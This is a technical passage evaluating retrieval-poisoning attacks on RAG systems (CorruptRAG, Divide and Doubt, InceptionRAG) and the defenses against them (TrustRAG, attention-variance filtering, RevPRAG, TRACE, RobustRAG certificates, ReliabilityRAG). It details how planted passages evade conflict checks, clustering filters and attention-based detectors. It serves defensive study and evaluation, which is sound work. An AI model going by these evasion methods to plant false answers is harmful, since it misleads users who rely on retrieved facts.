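An attacker who expects honest passages to contradict a planted one can write the planted passage to account for the contradiction. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes CorruptRAG, which uses one passage that calls the true answer outdated and presents the false one as the result of newer data. If the check finds four passages that give 1931, the planted passage already contains a reason to discount them. The attacker needs to know the true answer but has no access to the retriever's parameters, the collection or the answering model.

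The attack has two forms. One fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the result as a natural statement. On NQ with GPT-4o-mini, their ASRs were 97% and 95%, compared with 69% for a single PoisonedRAG passage. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference. The attack also worked without individual words such as "outdated" and "latest", so a filter for such words would not stop it.

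Four defenses did little against it on NQ:

| Defense | Template form | Rewritten form |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the question before retrieval | 91% | 90% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in passages | 94% | 92% |
| Having a language model detect malicious passages | 94% | 92% |
| Adding correct passages | 80% | 81% |

The language-model detector flagged 10% of the planted passages and 20% of the honest ones, which is worse than flagging at random. None of the four is a conflict-based defense. The closest evidence is a test by Jung and colleagues, in which one CorruptRAG passage had an attack success rate of 30% against TrustRAG on HotpotQA. TrustRAG thus blocks many false corrections, but far from all.

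AuthChain, an attack that Chang, Li and colleagues published in 2025, also needs only one passage. It supports the false answer with a chain of evidence and signs of authority. In the bridge example, the passage might link the opening to a contractor, the contractor to a completion record, and the record to 1947. A check that favors thorough passages would tend to rank this one above an accurate one that only mentions 1931.

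### Divide and Doubt

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack designed for defenses that compare passages. The attacker plants five passages per question. Four support the false answer, each in a different style and with a different line of support. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer, for example by calling its origin uncertain, and then reports a later or independent check that favors the false one. It never states the true answer or tells the model which source to trust.

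One language model writes the passages, and another confirms that each passage supports the false answer on its own. The attacker also limits the wording that any two passages share to a ROUGE-L score of at most 0.25, which is also the word-overlap threshold in TrustRAG's first stage. Chen and colleagues set this limit before the evaluation, without using any defense's output.

Divide and Doubt is designed with conflict-based defenses in mind, but it is not optimized against any of them because the attacker never sees a defense's decisions, the answering model's replies or the honest passages that the retriever returns. Its success rates are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker with feedback could achieve.

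Chen and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two datasets and retrieved five passages for each question. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the false answer and not the true one. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for attackers without access to the retriever.

| Defense | HotpotQA: PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA: Divide and Doubt | NQ: PoisonedRAG | NQ: Divide and Doubt |
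|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| Astute RAG | 48% | 63% | 32% | 38% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% | 4% | 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% | 4% | 19% |

Without a defense, the new attack is no stronger than PoisonedRAG, so its advantage comes almost entirely from getting past defenses. An attacker who also had the retriever's gradients reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 36–38% against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG on HotpotQA, and 27% on NQ. RAGuard, which examines the text of each passage, did worse on HotpotQA, where the ASR against it rose from 6% to 64%.

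Both attacks had similarly high success rates against four other defenses on HotpotQA, between 68% and 93%. One of these defenses, ReliabilityRAG, searches a graph of contradictions for a set of passages that agree. When nearly all five retrieved passages are planted, the largest set that agrees is the attacker's.

The results for TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG combine the effects of the clustering filter and the conflict check, but an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B helps separate them. The ASR was 93% without a defense and averaged 44% with these two. About 90% of the retrieved planted passages survived the clustering filter, so most of the reduction must have come from later steps. When Chen and colleagues dropped the limits on shared wording, only 43% of the passages survived the filter and the ASR fell to 27%. The conflict check thus roughly halves the success of passages that reach it, and the attacker's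 remaining success depends on evading the filter.

Comparing the 44% with the corresponding average for Qwen in the main experiment, 33%, also gives a rough idea of how precise these figures are. The two experiments used separately written sets of passages, and the gap of about ten points between them is larger than many of the differences between defenses.

Replacing one supporting passage with the one that casts doubt produced a modest but consistent gain in ASR, averaging 6 to 7 percentage points over nine system configurations. Switching the retriever from Contriever to DPR had a larger effect. It reduced the share of planted passages retrieved from 86% to 43%, and the average ASR over eight configurations from 59% to 41%.

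### The choice between memory and documents

A better prompt may reduce these success rates, but there is an argument that no rule for settling conflicts can work from the text alone:

1. Operators use retrieval because the model's memory may be outdated or incomplete.
2. Some passages that contradict memory are therefore true updates, and a useful system must accept them.
3. A check that favors memory rejects these updates.
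4. A check that favors the documents accepts false updates if they are well written.
5. If a false update resembles a true one in everything the check reads, the check must treat them alike.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which often fails when errors are accidental. Wang and colleagues studied 1,000 questions with ten Google Search results each. For 19.2% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly either from memory or with retrieval, but not both. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the documents in 52.6%. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80%. Such conflicts would therefore cause it to get about 4% of all questions wrong, compared with 9% for always trusting the documents and 10% for always trusting memory.

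Accidental errors often come with clues, such as a confused passage or a lack of support elsewhere. An attacker tries to remove those clues, so the 80% figure can't be used to estimate performance under attack.

Suppose the model remembers that the Halden Street Bridge opened in 1931, and four retrieved passages agree. The city archive then finds the opening certificate and announces that the bridge opened in 1932, because 1931 was only the year workers finished the steel frame. In another version of the story, the archive has found nothing, and an attacker posts a similar announcement that gives 1947. Simple rules would have these results:

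| Rule | Real correction to 1932 | Fake correction to 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model's memory | Wrongly rejected | Correctly rejected |
| Trust the majority of passages | Wrongly rejected | Correctly rejected |
| Trust the newest passage | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted |

Astute RAG weighs several criteria, but it would probably reject both corrections because memory, frequency and confirmation by other sources all favor 1931. If several newspapers repeated the archive's announcement, it might accept the real correction, but an attacker could imitate that repetition with several varied passages.

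The trade-off has a simple form. Let a be the probability that the check accepts a correction, and suppose real and fake corrections look the same to it. Then

share of true updates rejected + share of fake updates accepted = (1 − a) + a = 1.

Changing the prompt or the threshold changes a, but the two error rates still add up to 100%. If real corrections are much more common than fake ones, accepting all of them produces the fewest errors, but an attacker can choose the questions where an error does the most harm.

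An evaluator can measure how far a real system is from this worst case by testing it on two sets of facts. Facts in the first set changed after the model's training, and genuine documents report the changes. Facts in the second set are similar but did not change, and fake documents, matched to the genuine ones in style and number, claim that they did. The evaluator first confirms that the model gives the old answers without documents, then reports the share of true updates and the share of fake updates that the system accepts. If the two shares are close, the check can't tell true updates from fake ones, however low its ASR on a standard benchmark.

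The test should also include questions the model can't answer from memory, such as those about an organization's private files. TrustRAG's model should then respond that it doesn't know, which leaves the defense with only the retrieved documents to compare. An evaluator should report results on these questions separately, because success on well-known facts could otherwise hide failures on private ones.

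### Dates and named sources

One reply to the argument is that a check can use information besides the text, such as a document's date. If a document is newer than the model's training data, a claim's absence from the model's memory is weak evidence against the claim. This matters most for facts that change, such as who is mayor. A bridge's opening year doesn't change, so a document that gives a different year needs to explain why the old one was wrong.

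Dates do little to separate a real correction from a fake one, since both are new. An attacker can also write any date into a passage, and CorruptRAG succeeds partly by presenting its claim as recent. The date when the operator's system first saw a document is harder to fake, but it shows only when the text arrived. None of the four defenses described above checks dates, so their results don't show how much dates would help.

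Knowing who published a document is more useful. An attacker can copy the style of the city archive's announcement but may be unable to publish it on the archive's website. This helps only if the system gives the archive more weight than an unknown site, which language models seem to do badly. In an experiment reported in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models given claims attributed to named sources changed their answers more for popular sources, but not for more reliable ones. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at judging sources.

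The experiment told the models the source directly and did not use a full retrieval system, though telling them that the claims came from the web made no difference. Source labels helped Astute RAG only slightly, raising Gemini's overall accuracy from 58.6% to 59.2%, but those labels only distinguished memory from retrieved text. An operator who relies on named sources should therefore verify the publisher and decide how much weight it gets outside the model, for example with a list of sites that may correct a given kind of record. This won't help if the attacker can edit a page on a trusted site.

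### Asking for corroboration

A system could also accept a correction only when another source confirms it, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the CorruptRAG experiments, adding correct passages cut PoisonedRAG's ASR on NQ from 69% to 14%. It did much less against CorruptRAG, in which the attacker tells the model to expect many passages with the old answer. The same pattern appeared in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Supporting passages help only if the check gives them more weight than one persuasive passage that contradicts them.

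Giving a model more text to compare may not be enough either. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) tested a method in which the model compares a suspicious text with a version reconstructed using retrieved information. On misinformation about simple facts, this raised the detection rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, from 23% to 48%, so it still missed about half of the false texts. Adding only the retrieved descriptions to the prompt helped much less.

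The confirming sources must also be independent. The four supporting passages in Divide and Doubt look like separate sources but come from one attacker. A check that counts verified publishers would be harder to defeat than one that counts passages. It would also reject the real 1932 correction until a second publisher had checked the certificate, and a similar delay could be harmful for a product recall or a change in medical advice.

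### Reporting the disagreement

The system can show both answers and their sources instead of choosing one. It might reply that most sources give 1931 but that a recent announcement from the city archive gives 1932. A user could then check the announcement. With the fake correction, the reply would name the site that gives 1947, and the user might notice that it isn't the archive's site.

The attack studies don't show how well this works, because none of them measured what users did with such a reply. Zou and colleagues' scoring rule counts a reply that mentions both years as a successful attack, while Chen and colleagues' stricter rule counts it as a failed one. A proper test would show people replies with real and fake corrections and record how often they end up with the right year.

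If the system reported every disagreement, an attacker could also make a settled fact look disputed by planting a single passage. The system could require a verified publisher before it mentions a correction, but it would then depend on the same judgments about sources. Showing both answers also doesn't help an automated agent that must enter one year in a form, unless it can leave the field blank or ask a person.

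## Testing detectors that read the model's attention and internal states

A defense can also examine how the model uses each passage when it writes the answer. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary and colleagues argue for this approach as follows:

1. The attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages.
2. The honest passages agree on a different answer.
3. If the model still gives the attacker's answer, the planted passages must have influenced it far more than the honest ones did.
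4. That imbalance should be measurable inside the model, however natural the planted text looks.

They conclude that a passage strong enough to change the answer is easier to detect, and that toning it down to avoid detection makes it less effective.

The argument depends on the second step. If four passages give 1931 as the year the Halden Street Bridge opened, a single planted passage giving 1947 has to outweigh all four. If only one does, the planted passage needs no more influence than a useful legitimate passage normally has.

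### Stealth as a guessing game

Choudhary and colleagues define stealth through a game with three players:

1. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves the top passages from the clean collection.
2. The attacker writes a limited number of planted passages, and the arbiter retrieves again with these in the collection.
3. The arbiter gives the defender the question and both sets of passages in random order.
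4. The defender guesses which set contains planted text.

Guessing at random wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is

advantage = |P(defender wins) − 1/2|.

An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power can have an advantage greater than τ. Testing one defender can therefore show that an attack isn't stealthy, but can't show that it is.

### From attention weights to a filter

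When a language model generates a token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each one contributes to the calculation. These weights differ between the model's layers and between the parallel units, called heads, in each layer. Choudhary and colleagues average them all, so that A[i, j] is the mean attention from answer token i to input token j. A passage's score is

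Score(z) = sum of A[i, j] over all answer tokens i and the α most-attended tokens j in passage z,

where α is 5, 10 or ∞ (every token in the passage). Dividing by the total for all retrieved passages gives the normalized passage attention score, a percentage. With ten honest passages, each gets roughly 10%.

The Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) works as follows:

1. It sorts the passages by attention, because models tend to attend more to text near the end of the prompt.
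2. It computes the normalized scores and their variance.
3. If the variance is at most 26.2, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it removes the passage with the highest score and returns to step 2, until it has removed as many passages as the attacker is assumed to control.

The threshold of 26.2 is the mean variance on clean questions from one dataset plus one standard deviation.

Suppose the bridge system retrieves one planted passage and nine clean ones, and answers 1947. The planted passage scores 28, and the others score 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6. The mean is 10 and the variance is 37.2, so the filter removes the planted passage. In a clean set with scores of 18, 14, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, the variance is 14, so the filter removes nothing.

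The threshold leaves an attacker some room. If m of the ten passages are planted, each scores d points above 10, and the honest passages all score the same, then

variance = m · d² / (10 − m).

One planted passage can therefore receive up to 25% of the attention without exceeding the threshold. Two can receive up to 40% between them, and four can receive up to 65%. These limits are lower in practice because the scores of honest passages also vary, but spreading influence over more passages still helps the attacker.

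### Results against attacks that ignore the filter

A defender that picks the set with the higher variance won the guessing game 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. The test included only attacks that had succeeded without a defense. The win rate ranged from 41%, worse than chance, to 99%, depending on the model, dataset, attack and α.

The filter removed the planted passage in 86% of successful attacks. The 78% is not its detection rate, because that figure depends on comparing the retrieved set with a clean copy, which an operator does not have. The filter also removed a passage from 24% of clean sets, or about 2.4% of honest passages, because it could remove only one of the ten passages in each set.

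The main experiments used 100 questions per dataset and ten passages from Google Search. One of the datasets, RealtimeQA, contains questions about recent news. Choudhary and colleagues inserted one planted passage directly into each retrieved set, so they didn't test whether a retriever would return it. The table averages their results over five models and two attacks, PoisonedRAG and a prompt injection, with α = ∞. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the attack success rate (ASR).

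| Dataset | No defense | AV Filter | RobustRAG (keyword voting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 61%, 24% | 58%, 8% | 56%, 5% |
| RealtimeQA | 66%, 33% | 61%, 7% | 56%, 5% |
| NQ | 60%, 22% | 56%, 7% | 54%, 2% |

The filter preserved more clean accuracy than RobustRAG but let slightly more attacks succeed. Accuracy under attack was 51–59% with the filter, 53–54% with RobustRAG and 41–44% without a defense.

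Choudhary and colleagues report lower average ASRs for the filter, 4.8% to 6.6%. Those averages match the results from using the best of the three α values in each setting, but an operator couldn't know in advance which value would work best. The choice of α can matter a lot. When Llama 2 answered HotpotQA questions from Wikipedia passages, the prompt injection succeeded 90% of the time without a defense, 10% with α = 10 and 44% with α = ∞.

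Passage length probably explains part of this. With α = ∞, longer passages can collect more attention because they have more tokens. The PoisonedRAG passages were about twice as long as the honest ones, partly because Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text in each. In the guessing game, α = ∞ beat α = 5 in 10 of 12 settings with these passages, but lost in 9 of 12 with the shorter prompt injections. An evaluator should include planted passages of ordinary length.

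The filter also did worse against some attacks that weren't designed to evade it. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, CorruptRAG's single "correction" succeeded 63% of the time without a defense, 39% with the filter at α = ∞, and 15% with it at α = 5.

### The adaptive test

Choudhary and colleagues then attacked their own filter. They started from PoisonedRAG passages and minimized

L = L₁ + 0.1 · L₂,

where L₁ is low when the model is likely to give the target answer and L₂ is the variance of the attention scores. They chose the weight of 0.1 after also trying 0.01 and 1. The attacker could read the model's parameters and knew the exact honest passages that would accompany the planted one.

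The attacks used two optimizers developed for jailbreaks. GCG uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, while AutoDAN repeatedly varies a text and keeps the best versions. Each cell gives the ASR, then the accuracy under attack, for 20 questions.

| Model and optimizer | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GCG | 15%, 55% | 30%, 35% | 10%, 15% |
| Llama 2, AutoDAN | 35%, 35% | 20%, 40% | 10%, 25% |
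| Mistral-7B, GCG | 25%, 50% | 25%, 25% | 35%, 35% |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 20%, 50% | 15%, 20% | 25%, 30% |

The average ASR was 22%, compared with 7% for ordinary PoisonedRAG passages against the same filter and models. The highest ASR, 35%, came from attacks succeeding on seven of 20 questions, so its 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 59%.

Choudhary and colleagues point out that the adaptive ASR stayed below that of undefended RAG, but the comparison isn't fair because the adaptive ASR comes from 20 questions and the undefended ASR from the full 100. They favored questions on which earlier attacks had succeeded when choosing the 20, so the undefended ASR on those would probably be much higher than on all 100.

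About 43% of the answers were neither correct nor the attacker's. With Llama 2 and GCG on NQ, the ASR was only 10%, but accuracy was also low, at 15%. Dahal and Xiong warn that the ASR alone does not reveal failures of this kind.

### Does the cost of the attack show that the filter works?

The adaptive attack was slow. Choudhary and colleagues report up to about 10,000 seconds per question in their main text, but their detailed results range from 6,233 to 18,617 seconds (1.7 to 5.2 hours). They regard the attack as an extreme case and not a practical threat, because it needs so much computing time and access and must start again for each question. These requirements are a real obstacle for an attacker who wants to change thousands of answers.

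The computing time required is much less reassuring if the attacker cares about one valuable answer. The attack takes a few hours on one GPU, far less than the day on a GPU cluster that Nasr and colleagues would allow an attacker. An attacker without the required access could also run the same open model and optimize over several plausible sets of honest passages, although that would probably lower the success rate.

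The runtime also reflects the optimizers as much as the filter, since GCG and AutoDAN are slow on undefended models too. Gradient methods are often weak on text as well. Choudhary and colleagues, who designed the filter, ran both attacks for 100 steps with only one planted passage, and didn't report whether a larger budget would have raised the ASR. Their test was a worthwhile first attempt and more than most defenses receive, but its results are lower bounds on the ASR.

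A later attack supports this more cautious reading. *InceptionRAG* reports a test against AV Filter in which the attacker planted two passages among ten and could otherwise only ask questions and read the answers.

| Dataset | InceptionRAG, no defense | InceptionRAG, AV Filter | PoisonedRAG, AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 88% | 72% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| MS-MARCO | 83% | 60% | 37% |

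The attack took about 42 model calls per question, including the calls from an initial search averaged over 100 questions. It was partly adaptive, because the attacker tried up to ten variations if the filter blocked the first version, but it never read the attention scores.

The two teams used different answering models and sources of passages, and their filter settings may have differed, so 22% and 72% are only roughly comparable. The planted passages also contained text presenting them as authoritative, which makes the attack closer to prompt injection than to planting a plain false fact. Still, the attack takes far less computation than the original adaptive test and succeeds more often, so that test's long runtimes are not evidence of how much effort an attacker needs.

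This result doesn't disprove the general trade-off between influence and stealth. Attention is only a proxy for influence, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, and an attacker may be able to lower attention without losing much influence. Removing each passage in turn and measuring how much the answer's probability changes would be more direct, but it requires many more runs of the model. Even if every successful attack leaves some trace, finding it may take too much computing time to be practical, a question Choudhary and colleagues leave open.

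### When the assumptions fail

Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions behind the filter.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Planted passages are a minority | They share the attention, so the variance falls. With four planted among ten, PoisonedRAG's ASR was 33% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA despite the filter. |
| Honest passages agree, and at least two support the answer | The only passage that gives 1931 may attract the most attention, and the filter may remove it. |
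| The defender can read attention weights | The defender needs a second, open model as a stand-in, whose attention may differ from that of the model that answers. |
| The attack aims at a particular answer | The planted text may not attract unusual attention. Nobody has tested the filter against attacks that change the style of answers or extract private data. |

The first limit applies to any method that relies only on the retrieved passages, not just those that use attention, because no such method can guarantee the right answer if most of the passages are planted.

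The second assumption matters more in ordinary use. On NQ, the filter removed a passage from 36% of clean sets with both Mistral-7B and Llama 2, compared with 9–11% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA. Accuracy on NQ fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, so most removals did no harm. The drop should be larger when documents usually state each fact only once, and an operator can measure it by running the filter on clean questions with a single supporting passage.

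A defender can meet the third assumption by using a stand-in model. GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B's instead, and reduced the attack success rate to 2–11%, depending on the dataset and attack. But an attacker can download the same stand-in and optimize against it, even if the answering model is secret.

The stand-in also worked less well in some settings. On NQ, the prompt injection still succeeded 11% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 6% when Mistral-7B both answered the question and supplied the attention weights.

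*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) changes the model's attention instead of measuring it, and removes no passages.

### Detectors trained on examples of attacks

AV Filter applies a fixed rule to one statistic. Other detectors learn from examples what a poisoned answer looks like inside the model.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, trained a simple classifier, D-SCAN, on several measures of how attention is spread over tokens and documents. They too found that attention concentrates on planted passages. When two of the five passages came from PoisonedRAG, D-SCAN had an AUROC of 0.83–0.93 on three sets of multi-step questions, meaning it scored a random poisoned case as more suspicious than a random clean one 83–93% of the time. These figures combine ten generated answers per question. With one answer, the AUROC was 0.80–0.88.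 Ren and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, used activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. RevPRAG works as follows:

1. It records the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, just before the model begins to answer.
2. A neural network turns them into a short vector. Training places examples of the same kind close together and moves correct and poisoned examples apart.
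3. RevPRAG compares the new vector with 100 labeled examples and copies the label of the nearest one.

Across five models and three datasets, RevPRAG caught 97–99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1–7% of correct ones. It did about as well when one of five passages was planted as when all five were.

The original test of RevPRAG was easier than real use because it compared correct answers from clean passages with successful attacks. It left out failed attacks and ordinary wrong answers, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize errors in general. When Ren and colleagues retested RevPRAG on multi-step questions with two planted passages among five, its AUROC was only 0.71–0.75. The two tests differed in several ways, but the gap shows that the original rates may not carry over to another system.

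Tan and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack either, though they acknowledge that publishing their code may lead to such attacks. An attacker with the same open model could train a copy of the detector, then optimize a passage so that the model gives the false answer while the resulting vector stays close to those of the correct examples. Carlini and Wagner defeated image detectors in much the same way, so RevPRAG's high detection rates are weak evidence that it would stop this attacker.

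### Tracing the words that drive the answer

TRACE, a method from June 2026, looks for influential words that recur across passages. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure the influence of a token with embedding xᵢ as

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖,

where the gradient is taken with respect to xᵢ, x is the whole input and y is a fixed phrase such as "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a small change to the token would strongly affect the probability of that phrase. The method has four steps:

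1. TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question.
2. It joins neighboring tokens into phrases and keeps those that appear in at least four of the five passages.
3. It repeats the calculation with each of these phrases as y.
4. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in at least three passages.

If five planted passages all give 1947, that year is likely to pass both rounds. So TRACE often identifies the attacker's answer when it detects the attack.

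With these thresholds, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. In 81% of attacks, the words it found included at least part of the attacker's answer. Clean passages can also agree with each other, and the false-positive rate was 39% on 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screening step, not an automatic block.

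TRACE was tested only against PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages and five retrieved, and not against an attacker who knew about it. Its thresholds suggest that such an attacker could easily evade it by planting only three passages. TRACE requires four passages to share an influential phrase, so it would miss the attack unless an honest passage happened to contain that phrase too. Wording the false answer differently in each passage might also work. Chen, Chen and colleagues say they have not validated TRACE against single planted passages or paraphrased answers.

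TRACE and AV Filter thus have nearly opposite weaknesses, since TRACE needs several passages that agree and AV Filter needs a few that stand out. Running both might leave the attacker fewer options, but attacks that fall between these two cases still need testing. With ten retrieved passages, an evaluator could plant two or three that word the false answer differently and optimize them against both scores at once.

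## Testing defenses that come with a proof

A detector may pass a test only because the attacks were weak. A certified defense, by contrast, comes with a proof that its answer stays correct if at most a stated number of retrieved passages are planted, whatever those passages contain. No adaptive attack can succeed while the proof's assumptions hold, so an attacker has to make them false. An evaluator should therefore check how often the assumptions hold on the operator's own questions.

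### How RobustRAG combines separate answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and, for multiple-choice questions, takes a majority vote. Voting works poorly on free text, where "1931" and "it opened in 1931" would count as different answers, so Xiang and colleagues developed two other methods.

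The keyword method works as follows:

1. The model answers from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. RobustRAG lists the keywords in each answer and counts each one once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer.
4. The model answers the question again from these keywords alone, in alphabetical order and without the passages.

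The decoding method combines probabilities instead of finished answers. Before each token, the model computes the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. It chooses the token with the highest total if that total exceeds the second-highest by more than a threshold η, which is zero for short answers. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any passages. No probability exceeds 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

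### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate applies to one question and one number of planted passages, m. If a is the correct answer and M(r, a) is the score of a reply r, the question has a certificate at level τ when

M(r, a) ≥ τ for every reply r that RobustRAG could give after an attacker adds any m passages to the retrieved set.

The attacker may know everything about the system, write anything in the m passages and place them at any rank. For factual questions, the score is 1 if the correct answer appears in the reply and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with a certificate at level 1.

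A certified reply always contains the correct answer, but it may also contain the false one. For example, a reply that gives both 1931 and 1947 as possible opening years would satisfy the certificate but count as a successful attack under the scoring rule in *PoisonedRAG*.

To compute a certificate, the evaluator needs the correct answer and a retrieved set known to be clean. Both are available in a test set but not in a running system. Certified accuracy therefore describes how well the defense does on questions like those in the test, and doesn't guarantee any particular live answer.

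### One planted passage in ten, then six

Suppose the bridge question is multiple choice. Four of the ten passages lead the model to vote for 1931, and the other six produce no vote. An attacker who adds m passages pushes out the m lowest-ranked original ones. The question has a certificate if 1931 leads by more than m votes among the original passages that remain, because the attacker can add at most m votes to a rival answer.

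With one planted passage, 1931 wins by four votes to one, or by three to one if the planted passage pushes out one of the four that give 1931. The question therefore has a certificate against one planted passage. If all four of those passages rank in the top seven, the certificate covers up to three planted passages.

With six planted passages, only the top four original ones remain. Even if all four give 1931, the planted answer, 1947, wins by six votes to four. This doesn't contradict the proof, since the question has no certificate for six planted passages.

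An attacker who can edit existing passages is more dangerous, because each edit can remove a vote for 1931 and add one for 1947. One edit makes the vote three to one, and two make it a tie, so the certificate covers only one edit. Xiang and colleagues also show how to certify answers against edits, and an operator whose users can change each other's documents needs that version of the certificate.

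The decoding method gives a similar result. Suppose the four honest passages give the token for 1931 a total of 3.6 and every other token at most 0.2. Each planted passage can add at most 1.0 to the token for 1947, so three can't overturn the lead of at least 3.4, but six can.

The keyword method does worse on this question. With one planted passage, five passages produce an answer, so the threshold is min(1, 3) = 1 and both years pass it. The model then has to choose between 1931 and 1947 without being given the number of passages that support each. If at least six passages had produced an answer, a keyword would have needed two mentions, and the method would have dropped 1947.

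The published procedure for certifying the keyword method doesn't seem to handle this case. It covers only keywords from honest answers, which is valid only if the threshold is higher than the number of planted passages. An evaluator should check that the code doesn't certify questions where the threshold is at or below that number. If it does, the certified accuracy of the keyword method may be too high.

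### The gap between certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested both methods on 100 questions per dataset, using ten passages from Google Search for each question, one of them planted. Each table cell gives accuracy without an attack, certified accuracy, and accuracy measured under the PoisonedRAG attack.

| Model and method | RealtimeQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, keywords | 71%, 38%, 72% | 61%, 26%, 64% |
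| Mistral-7B, decoding | 62%, 37%, 56% | 62%, 29%, 63% |
| Llama 2, keywords | 64%, 34%, 64% | 56%, 31%, 55% |
| Llama 2, decoding | 61%, 31%, 60% | 53%, 36%, 51% |

In the first row, RobustRAG answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under attack, but Xiang and colleagues could certify only 38%. For about a third of the questions, there is neither a proof nor a successful attack. A stronger attack would probably succeed on some of them. Others may be safe but hard to certify, because the procedure doesn't certify an answer if that would require checking too many sets of keywords. If the certificates are valid, accuracy on the full set of questions against the strongest possible attack is between 38% and 72%.

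The gap was much smaller for multiple-choice questions. With Mistral-7B, majority voting had a clean accuracy of 81% and a certified accuracy of 71%. Much of the gap for free text therefore probably comes from the difficulty of combining text rather than from a shortage of honest passages.

Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages rises, and reaches zero when five of the ten are planted. Some certified scores for longer texts are only estimates. When a biography question had too many possible replies to score them all, Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 and took the lowest score, so an unsampled reply may score lower.

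### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers to decide which passages to keep:

1. The model answers from each passage alone, and passages that produce no answer drop out.
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement supports or contradicts another, compares every pair of answers.
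3. ReliabilityRAG draws a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins any two passages whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest group of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. If several groups tie, it chooses the one with the highest-ranked passages.
5. The model answers the question from the passages in that group.

On the bridge question with one planted passage, the four passages that give 1931 form the largest group. With six planted passages, the six that give 1947 form the largest group. If two passages gave each year, the group containing the highest-ranked passage would be chosen.

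Checking every possible group is fast for up to about 20 passages. For larger sets, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two passages each, favoring higher-ranked passages. The model answers from each sample, and ReliabilityRAG then uses the graph to compare those answers.

Shen and colleagues prove that if the NLI model makes no errors and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the selected group is exactly the honest passages. They assume that every retrieved passage is relevant, so in the bridge example, fewer than half of the passages that give a date can be planted.

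A second proof allows for NLI errors, but only at low rates. It requires that at most a fifth of the passages are planted, and shows that the chance of selecting a planted one becomes very small as the number of passages grows. With 20 passages, four of them planted, and one reasonable choice of the proof's constants, the proof holds only if the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers less than 1.6% of the time. With 100 passages, this limit falls to 0.3%. An NLI model doesn't become more accurate when the system retrieves more passages, so the guarantee stops applying at some point.

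The second proof also assumes that NLI errors are independent, but an attacker can cause the same error in every comparison. Shen and colleagues tested this by planting a passage that tells the language model to give both answers, such as "1931 or 1947". The NLI model rarely treats that answer as contradicting "1931". With 50 passages and the planted one ranked first, ReliabilityRAG selected it for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the language model often chose the correct answer of the two. A stronger test would look for a passage that makes the language model give both answers when it reads the passage alone, but favor 1947 when it reads the passage with others.

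Even the 61% for the ordinary attack is surprising. In Shen and colleagues' worked example for the sampling version, planted passages have a tenth of the total weight, and the probability that most samples are clean is at least 97.9%. In the experiment, the first of 50 passages also had about a tenth of the weight. Shen and colleagues point out that many retrieved passages were irrelevant, and once those drop out, the planted passage has a much larger share of what remains.

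Another of their tests raises doubts about why the defense works. They reversed each NLI judgment with a probability of 50%, which made the graph completely random. With Mistral-7B, ten RealtimeQA passages and a planted instruction in the last one, accuracy was 12% without a defense, 51% with the random graph and 60% with the real one. Most of the gain therefore didn't come from detecting contradictions. It may have come from giving the model fewer passages and favoring high-ranked ones. The measured robustness is real, but it is weak evidence that the defense works through the mechanism in the proofs.

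### RADAR: an exact solution to a different problem

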